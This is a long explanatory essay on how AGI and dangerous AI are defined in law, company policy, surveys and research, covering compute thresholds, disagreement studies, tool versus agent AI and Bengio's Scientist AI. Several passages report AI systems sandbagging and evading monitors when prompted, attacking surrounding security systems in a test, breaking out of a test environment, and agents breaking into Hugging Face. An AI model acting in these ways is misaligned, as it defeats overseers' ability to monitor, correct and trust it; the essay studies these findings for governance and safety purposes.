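The Act defines a "general-purpose AI" model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not refer to human ability, so many existing models qualify. Their developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a class meant for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point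 operations (single steps of arithmetic).

A common estimate of the number of operations is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and fall just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and fall above it. The developer would then have to notify the European Commission, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. It could try to show that its model doesn't belong in the class. The Commission can also add models below the line, or move the line.

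Maas mentions the criterion that people should be able to tell in advance whether a law will apply to a model. This favors rules based on computing power, because developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin, but not how well the finished model will be able to attack a browser. The drawback is that computing power measures what went into a model rather than what it can do, and a carefully trained small model may answer questions about viruses better than a large one trained inefficiently.

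The EU combines the two approaches. It uses an indicator of general strength to decide which companies must look for dangers, and a voluntary code of practice then lists four: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about the company's regulatory obligations, sets risk tiers for the same four dangers.

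### OpenAI's proposal for general limits

By December 2026, OpenAI's leaders also wanted a trigger based on general strength. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed common standards limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set level. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. A list of particular hazards would not capture that danger, because it comes from the size of the gap between AI and people.

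They suggested measuring the levels mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

Each $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

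Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage exactly the same probability, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 2,000. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4, even though they predicted the passage equally well. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

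Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The change of harness that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would not have affected its perplexity either. OpenAI also wants to use other tests, and its criteria for passing the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which is a much more specific question than how strong it is.

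### When a legal term stops serving its purpose

Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose wording doesn't match their purpose. A law has a goal, such as keeping military technology from rivals, but it has to name an object or activity as a stand-in for that goal. The rule fails if lawmakers misunderstood the technology when they wrote it, or if the technology then changes. The American export threshold of the 1990s failed because the technology changed and ordinary computers exceeded it. Maas adds that the controls may even have damaged national security by holding back American computer firms.

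Another of his examples is the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union kept to the wording but defeated its purpose by developing a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without strictly putting them in orbit.

The EU's threshold could become outdated, as the export controls did. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After two years, a model that once needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need only about 10<sup>24</sup>, and would escape the presumption while being just as dangerous. Cheaper chips would also push more models that are harmless above the threshold. The Commission can revise the number, but American officials could revise theirs too, and the export controls still became outdated.

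Capability thresholds are more vulnerable to the Soviet kind of loophole. OpenAI's first condition for Critical requires a model to work without human help, so a model that needed an occasional hint wouldn't meet this condition, even though a criminal could easily supply the hints. Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a score of 100% on ExploitBench can't distinguish Astra from a stronger successor. But OpenAI's condition has one advantage over a fixed number of operations: it refers to well-protected systems, so the standard should rise as defenders repair their software. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to consider whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders.

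Capability thresholds therefore track danger more closely, while computing thresholds are easier to apply in advance and harder to dispute. The AGI clause used a profit threshold, but profits are a poor guide to danger and nobody knows them in advance.

### Who chooses the words

A definition can affect policy before anyone writes a law. Krafft and colleagues, whom Maas cites, found that researchers use functional definitions of AI, while policymakers use more human-centred ones. An official who thinks of AI as an imitation of a person might worry about a talking robot and overlook software that ranks benefit claims, because the software doesn't seem human. Maas also cites work by Murdick and others showing that the definition of "AI research" affects which measures people use to compare countries, and so which country seems to be ahead.

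The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" of September 2026 unusually uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The same month, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which China called an AI dialogue in its own statement. Both governments mean the same talks, so the different names may not harm diplomacy.

It could do more harm in legislation. As Maas points out, courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning. Official usage helps shape that meaning. If people get used to calling every chatbot "super intelligence", a bill to ban superintelligence will sound like a bill to ban chatbots. Its supporters would then have to rely entirely on the bill's definitions, and those in Sanders and Casar's proposal are already awkward.

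### Hazards that are not on the list

A company that tests for three dangers may miss a fourth, and it can also remove a danger from its list. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns. Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which suggests that regulation can restore dangers that a company leaves off its list.

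Loss of control is a more serious omission. The "research categories" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* include several abilities that would help a system escape human control, such as copying itself and undermining safeguards. The company studies these abilities but hasn't given them the High and Critical thresholds that would trigger duties. The 2025 commentary pointed out that cyber security was the only tracked category that required safeguards against misalignment. If Astra had been equally hard to control but worse at hacking, the framework might have required much less.

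Another difficulty is that thresholds measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the summer's break-in, so less capable systems must have carried it out. The company later built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of runs, while Astra, which has the more alarming rating, never did. OpenAI has since cautioned that such results don't establish how Astra will behave in other settings, partly because models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

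Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that loss of control requires particular abilities too. A system would have to get past its monitors, break into other computers and keep itself running, and testers can look for each of these abilities. This is a good reply and a reason to turn OpenAI's research categories into full thresholds, but testing for particular abilities doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought of. To find those, someone has to examine strong models without knowing what to look for, and a general measure such as computing power is a reasonable way to choose the models.

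Both methods depend on tests that reveal what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra would hide its abilities unprompted. But a model that hid its abilities could stay below every threshold on the list.

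## How much of the disagreement is about words

OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest features without first settling whether Astra was an AGI. This suggests that some of the argument about the word is unnecessary. An agreed glossary would end the disagreement about AI risk if most of it were about words like this one, but would only help the two sides understand each other if most of it is about how AI will behave.

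### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to tell these cases apart in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Both parties try to restate their disagreement without the contested word. If they no longer disagree, the dispute was verbal. If one of them accepts a restated claim that the other rejects, and the claim was part of the original argument, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word.

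William James gives the example of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Two people who agree on both points may still answer differently, but they don't disagree about how the man or the squirrel moved.

Some arguments about AGI are almost entirely about words. In 2023, researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

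Most arguments are mixed. Suppose Ana says that AGI is already here and has done no great harm, so it isn't dangerous. Ben says that AGI is ten years away and could kill everyone. Once they stop using the word, they give these answers:

| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Can software now do many office tasks as well as an ordinary employee? | Yes | Yes |
| Can any system now run a large company for a year without help? | No | No |
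| When will one be able to? | In about ten years | In about ten years |
| Could today's systems defeat humanity? | No | No |
| Would a system that plans better than its owners let them switch it off? | Yes, if engineers design it well | Probably not |

Ana and Ben disagreed about whether AGI is near only because they used the word differently. They expect the same systems at the same time. They do disagree about danger, as the last row shows, but using "AGI" for different systems had hidden this. Ana's original argument does little to support her answer in that row, since it was about today's office software and Ben was worried about something much more capable.

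A restated question can also contain contested words, such as "without help". Aguilera Briones points out that even a plain phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or how much access and effort each side gets. Ana and Ben would have to repeat the test until they reached words they both used the same way.

The test is also of little use in cases where the word itself has consequences, as it did in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft. Aguilera Briones compares "AGI" with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which people use both to describe a thing and to judge its worth. People keep arguing about such concepts after the facts are known. But Aguilera Briones limits the claim to matters that depend on the label, such as contracts, legal triggers and announcements that AGI has arrived. Research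 on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can proceed without the label.

### What survey answers depend on

The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about two milestones that sound almost the same. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

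Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation are decades apart. AI Impacts' 2023 survey covered 2,778 authors, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. It gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. The gap between the two dates shrank from 69 years to 56.

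The literal definitions don't easily explain this gap. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts asked only some participants about HLMI, so the survey did not force people to reconcile the two answers. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as including the time businesses need to adopt the machines. Some respondents may have thought of it that way, but the definition covers only whether people could build such machines. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so wide, but thinks the different definitions and ways of asking may have contributed.

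The way a question is framed can change people's forecasts even when its subject stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a milestone will have a given probability, such as 50%, and others for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of HLMI by 2045 should answer "2045" to the first question and, if asked about 2045, "50%" to the second. But Sarma and colleagues say such differences in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

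In the surveys, similar groups of people give conflicting answers to questions whose answers should be compatible. This suggests that many researchers have no firm date in mind and work one out when asked, influenced by whatever the question makes them think of. "Every task" may remind them of what software can already do, while "all occupations" may remind them of surgeons, priests and plumbers. These results are often cited as proof that people disagree because they define AGI differently, but the pattern is slightly different from a verbal dispute, in which two people have the same expectations and describe them in different words.

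The wording has less effect on whether forecasts move earlier or later. Between the last two surveys, the date for HLMI moved five years earlier and the date for full automation moved 18 years earlier. Both questions therefore show that researchers expect these milestones sooner than they used to, but a government deciding whether to reform pensions before 2050 could reach a different decision depending on which question it used.

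Researchers can disagree about AGI even when they are given the same definition. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI for them as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. "A wide range" is vague enough to explain some of this spread, but it explains less of the disagreement over methods. 52.4% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient. The poll was small and online, so the exact percentages matter less than the range of opinion.

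AI Impacts also asked researchers, without using "AGI", the most contested word, how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. About half therefore gave less than 10%. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, so the true division of opinion could be different. The survey still shows that researchers disagree about the danger when the question leaves out "AGI".

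### Advice to an imaginary president

Definitions can also affect what people recommend in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which participants had to advise the US president. In the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support because its AI had crossed a performance threshold that the company said amounted to AGI.

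Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Chalmers's test shows how much of this disagreement was verbal. Without the word "AGI", the participants would have had to ask whether the first country to build the system would keep its lead. The answer is a prediction that evidence could support or undermine. Some participants seem to have included this prediction in their definition, so that calling a system AGI already implied urgency. The participants wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether such a lead would last, which is a better question than whether the company's system met a definition.

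The exercise can't show how strong the effect of definitions was. The summary doesn't describe the organisers assigning participants different definitions and comparing the results, and a person who already feared China might have favoured a definition that made the situation seem urgent. Priorities mattered too, and could have divided two advisers who agreed completely about what AGI was. Participants who worried more about falling behind China recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

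Some policy experts have responded by choosing terms closer to the decisions they face. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) summarises a discussion whose participants thought definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to assessing strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether AI could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes. RAND similarly says its centre for the geopolitics of AGI is looking for common ground beyond arguments about definitions. People who use these terms can still disagree widely about when such systems will exist, as the Federation's participants did.

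### Where opposing arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count the sources of disagreement. It analyses arguments about AI in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summaries into conclusions and supporting premises. The models also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed.

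Koçak and colleagues then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They used the models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in a pair. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as real disagreements and searched these for conflicting premises. A conflict counted as a "root" if it didn't depend on any of the others.

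One pair joins Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can't control superintelligence. The two appeared in separate episodes, so this is a comparison of their arguments and not a conversation. The models found seven conflicts between them, three of which were roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could well-behaved AI systems defeat those that go rogue?
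- People have usually found ways to counter dangerous technologies, but does that help when the first failure could be the last?

The other four conflicts depended on the first root, the disagreement about how AI will develop. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades, while Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. If they agreed on how AI will develop, they would know which comparison to use.

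The table gives the average share of each kind of root in the three debates that Koçak and colleagues studied most closely.

| Kind of root | Example | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Can good AI systems stop bad ones? | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | Will superintelligence arrive gradually? | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current or past fact | Have countermeasures always followed new technologies? | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
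| Value | Is company from an AI as good as company from a person? | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definition | What counts as a genuine relationship? | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement in the debate about existential risk, and definitions for one in 25. Definitions made up about 5.5% of the premises in these arguments, so speakers didn't clash over them more often than you'd expect from how often they came up. Definitions account for a higher share in the debate about relationships, where optimists and pessimists can agree that an AI companion makes someone feel less lonely and still disagree about whether this is real human connection. But that share is based on only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the difference could be due to chance.

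### Reasons to doubt the 4%

The models had to guess at many of the definitions because speakers left 39.7% of their definitional premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. When two guests use "intelligence" differently and neither defines it, a model that misses the difference will probably put their disagreement in another category.

Some of the arguments listed as causal also depend heavily on what words mean. One group of optimists argued that genuine intelligence involves weighing many goals and constraints, so a truly intelligent machine wouldn't pursue a single catastrophic goal. Koçak and colleagues treat this as a causal mechanism, but the argument is weak if "intelligence" means only instrumental intelligence, in Müller and Cannon's sense.

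The method also removes many purely verbal disputes before counting. If Ana says AGI is here and Ben says it is ten years away, but they mean different things by "AGI", one person could hold both views without contradiction. A model that detected this would discard the pair. The models discarded 18% of the pairs about existential risk and 74% of those about relationships. Many of these pairs concerned different dangers, so the 18% does not estimate how much of the debate is verbal. However, the 4% describes only arguments that remained after the models screened for people talking past each other.

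Part of the contrast between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions comes from the difference between managing a risk and eliminating it. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. A person could believe both, much as passengers accept that airlines manage the risk of crashes but can't guarantee that none will happen. The two men do disagree about more than this, since Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final.

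Human reviewers checked only the early stages. Two doctoral students examined 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which is good evidence that the models represented the summaries faithfully. Nobody did a similar check of the labels that separate causal disputes from definitional ones. When the two models that did the initial work found the same conflict about existential risk, they gave it the same label 84.6% of the time. With this much disagreement, an estimate as small as 4% could easily be too low by half.

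The estimated share of disagreements rooted in definitions probably isn't low enough to change the main result. If the true share were three times as large, definitions would still account for only 12% of the roots, far behind causes and forecasts. The more serious limit is that all the speakers were guests on one podcast, whose host chose them and often asked them to explain their terms. The 7,526 pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, each used many times. Company announcements or parliamentary debates might contain much more confusion over words.

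### People who can ask each other what they mean

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Unlike guests on separate podcast episodes, they could ask each other what they meant by words such as "control". The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of prediction, and the concerned participants were all experts in the field. Over about two months, they discussed their reasons and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

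The sceptics and the concerned group had plenty of time to clear up misunderstandings, but their estimates hardly converged. At the end, the median probability they gave of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, one of the best cruxes they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute expected the answer to one such question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent support for their finding that the sides differ more over causes and forecasts than over values.

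The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The claim "AI is a serious threat to humanity" can therefore describe a belief that most of the participants shared to some degree or one that divided them sharply, depending on the period and outcomes it covers. Specifying both removed that ambiguity, but the groups still disagreed about this century, with one estimate more than 150 times the other.

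Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts may also explain some of the disagreement. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned tended to know the least about such concepts. The experts' answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent they can't control, though 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

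Some experts may therefore disagree with the pessimists only because they haven't encountered their main argument. This isn't a dispute about words, although learning a new term might help resolve it. But the survey doesn't show that explaining the argument would make people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read about it. LeCun knows the argument and rejects it. The disagreement between the two clusters may also be partly about words, since an expert who pictures a chatbot and one who pictures an autonomous system that runs a laboratory could both be right about the system they have in mind.

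### Setting the agenda

The surveys and the RAND exercise make definitions look important, while the podcast study makes them look almost irrelevant. The results can all be correct because they concern different stages of an argument. Koçak and colleagues compared the guests' conclusions only within the same topic, but a definition is likely to have the most influence earlier, when a speaker decides whether to talk about extinction, jobs or relationships.

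Someone who follows OpenAI's Charter and thinks of AGI as a machine that outperforms people at paid work will naturally ask what happens to wages, while someone who thinks of it as a machine that could defeat humanity will ask how to contain it. Neither has contradicted the other, but they could still compete for the same research grants and the attention of the same ministers.

One pair in the podcast study illustrates this. The economist Paul Krugman concluded that automation today is not a different kind of threat from earlier changes. The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded that talk of AGI and its alignment distracts people from immediate problems such as job losses. The models first classified these conclusions as incompatible, but then found no premise on which the two men disagreed. Krugman was arguing about how fast automation is eliminating jobs, and Ng was arguing about which problems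 deserve attention. A count of root disagreements will tend to leave out disputes about priorities like Ng's, which can have large practical effects.

Chalmers's test can also help here. If an official says that AGI is the most important problem in technology policy, someone can ask her to make the case without the word "AGI". She may mean that millions of people could lose their jobs by 2035, or that a machine could escape its owners' control. Her colleagues can then ask how likely that danger is and compare it with others. The test won't help them decide how to weigh unemployment against a small chance of extinction, because that is partly a question of values.

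### Why the words matter more as AGI gets closer

Loose definitions do less harm when the thing they describe is far away. Suppose AI will meet one definition of AGI six years before it meets another. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 45 years, and six more years would hardly have mattered to someone planning that far ahead. In the December 2024 survey, the median was only 18 years away, so six more years would have lengthened the wait by a third. If AI is one year from meeting the easier definition, a law that takes two years to pass would come a year after AI meets that definition but five years before it meets the harder one.

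There will also be a period when AI has met the easier definition but not the harder one, so one person can truthfully say that AGI has arrived and another that it is still years off. Astra already meets some of the proposed standards and fails others. An AI with balanced abilities might meet most of the standards at about the same time, but AI's abilities are so uneven that years could pass between meeting one standard and meeting the next. The public argument about words may therefore intensify even as researchers learn more about what the systems can do.

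With more precise words, people would at least know which kind of evidence they need. Koçak and colleagues suggest that forecasts can change as evidence accumulates and that research can narrow disputes about causes, while conflicts over values may call for negotiation. Their catalogue of arguments about existential risk includes 50 optimistic and 70 pessimistic lines of reasoning about whether engineers can shape a capable system's motives and keep it under control, or how quickly AI could gain decisive power. People can ask both questions without using "strong AI" or "AGI".

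## Whether general ability brings goals of its own

People who fear losing control of a capable system assume that it will pursue goals. Some definitions of strong AI, such as Legg and Hutter's, include the pursuit of goals, while others, such as the one used by Sarma and colleagues, are based only on performance. One person may therefore picture strong AI as an agent that acts to bring about a result, while another pictures a very good tool that answers a question and stops. If great general ability tends to bring goals with it, such a tool will be hard to build or to keep from becoming an agent. If it doesn't, people could have much of the benefit of strong AI with far less risk of it working against them.

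### The case for tool AI

The best-known argument for building tools rather than agents comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2012 while assessing the institute (now MIRI) for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He complained that the institute simply assumed an AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

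Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it and its likely consequences to the user. Programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all existing software, so he expected that they could do the same in an AGI. A tool might misunderstand a question, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

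Karnofsky also answered three objections. The first was that an AGI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. Karnofsky thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. The second was that an AGI would act in order to collect data, and he replied that it could instead report which data it needed and why. The third was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was to stop them. This last answer has not held up well, because large companies now build agents and sell them openly.

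### Why a planner might not stay a tool

Yudkowsky replied that "show the user a plan" is easy to say in English but hard to program. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but no human expert could confirm by looking at the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. The engineers would have to tell the system what counts as a good explanation. If it chose explanations by how well things turned out for the user, it might choose a useful falsehood. He also disputed the claim that software normally gives advice, since a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval.

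Another difficulty is that the best plan may call for an agent. Suppose a hospital director asks a tool AI how to shorten waiting times with the resources she has. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of those resources, so it may recommend that it run the appointments itself. The director can still refuse, and the recommendation doesn't show that the tool has a hidden aim, but even honest advice could persuade people to turn a tool into an agent.

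The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push in the same direction. If a person has to approve every decision, that person limits how fast the whole process can go. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the limit:

$$S=\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{k}}$$

Here $h$ is the person's share of the original time, $k$ is the speedup of the AI's part, and $S$ is the speedup of the whole process. If the person takes half the time and the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.98 times faster, and no further increase in the AI's speed can make it more than twice as fast. A trading firm that kept the person in the process would lose to a rival that had removed them.

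Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Branwen allows that the agent needs enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument compares only the best possible performance, and a buyer might accept a slightly worse tool if it were much safer. Branwen also summarises Bostrom's worry about "oracles", systems that only answer questions. An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or try to make the world simpler so that its predictions came true. These dangers are greatest if training rewards the system for its results over many questions rather than for each answer separately.

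Language models have given both sides some support. Training them to predict a fixed body of text produced broad ability with little initiative, which was closer to Karnofsky's picture than to his critics'. Companies then added training by trial and error and began selling the models as agents, as Branwen would have expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test.

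Karnofsky became much more worried about AI, but he didn't withdraw the distinction. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains that he had once guessed experts were unconcerned because they knew AI could remain a tool. He later concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

### Ability and autonomy

Morris and colleagues, who devised the "Levels of AGI" grid, grade autonomy separately from capability. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) lists their five roles for an AI, and the table illustrates these roles with a firm's bookkeeping.

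| Role of the AI | How the firm might keep its books |
|---|---|
| Tool | The accountant does the work and uses AI to add up columns |
| Consultant | The accountant asks AI to draft the tax return |
| Collaborator | The accountant and the AI divide the work between them |
| Expert | The AI runs the accounts, and the accountant gives it guidance |
| Agent | The AI runs the accounts by itself |

Morris and colleagues expect more capable systems to make higher levels of autonomy possible, and they attach risks to each level. According to *Defining AI Agents*, the risk of mass job losses appears at the fourth level. But Aguilera Briones stresses that autonomy has no effect on a system's capability grade, so a highly capable system that only answers questions can rank above a mediocre one that works alone.

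*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. Developers can make a very capable agent stop regularly to ask for the user's opinion, or let a weak one work alone on a simple, well-defined task. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* objects that levels like those of Morris and colleagues describe how people choose to deploy a system, and leave out the system's capacity for self-direction. This matters for safety because a firm's decision to restrict its AI to the role of consultant won't be enough if the AI looks for ways around the restriction.

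Aguirre thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because this combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them entirely. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but narrow, a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not very autonomous, and a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. *Keep the Future Human* lists "Tool AI" as a separate category, which can include competent agents if they are narrow and controllable.

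This is a helpful way to describe what to avoid, but systems with only two of the three properties can also be dangerous. A hacking program, for example, could be autonomous and highly skilled without being general. Autonomy is much easier to add than the other two. Once a company has a general and intelligent model, someone can run it in a loop that carries out each of its suggestions and prompts it for the next. A rule against combining all three would therefore have to cover what customers do with a model as well as how its developer trains it.

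### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent plan for separating intelligence from agency. It describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Engineers can make an agent safer by narrowing its knowledge, limiting its actions or preventing it from planning far ahead.

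Their own proposal, "Scientist AI", would have no goals in the world at all. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use the theories to answer questions with probabilities. In mathematical terms, it would approximate

$$P(a\mid q,D)=\sum_{t}P(a\mid q,t)\,P(t\mid D)$$

where $a$ is a possible answer to question $q$, $D$ is the data, and each $t$ is a theory. The system weights each theory's prediction by how probable the data make that theory.

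This would be useful for checking actions that other AI systems propose. Suppose an agent wants to change the software at a power station. Under a theory with a 90% probability of being true, the change has a 1% chance of causing a blackout. Under another theory, with a 10% probability, the chance is 60%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would therefore block the change, but would allow it if the risk were calculated from the likelier theory alone.

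Bengio and colleagues also want to stop predictions from influencing events. An election forecast might change how people vote, and a system could become more accurate by making self-fulfilling forecasts. They would therefore ask the Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no effect. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because training would reward the system for correct probabilities and not for the user's reaction. The training task would also have a single best solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system more accurate and safer. But a real system would only approximate that solution, and it could be hard to tell how closely.

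A guardrail would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action. If it allowed any action with less than a 0.1% chance of serious harm, an agent could take 10,000 actions that each had a 0.05% chance. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one serious harm would be about 99%.

The plan also can't prevent misuse by itself. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do, doing it, reporting the result and asking again, so they also want security measures and laws. On Branwen's claim that agents learn better, they argue that a system can use its probabilities to design good experiments without being an agent. This is still a research plan, and no one has yet shown whether such a system can match agents at real scientific work.

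### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest recent evidence about how capable agents behave comes from this summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that broke in were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which required each one to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group.

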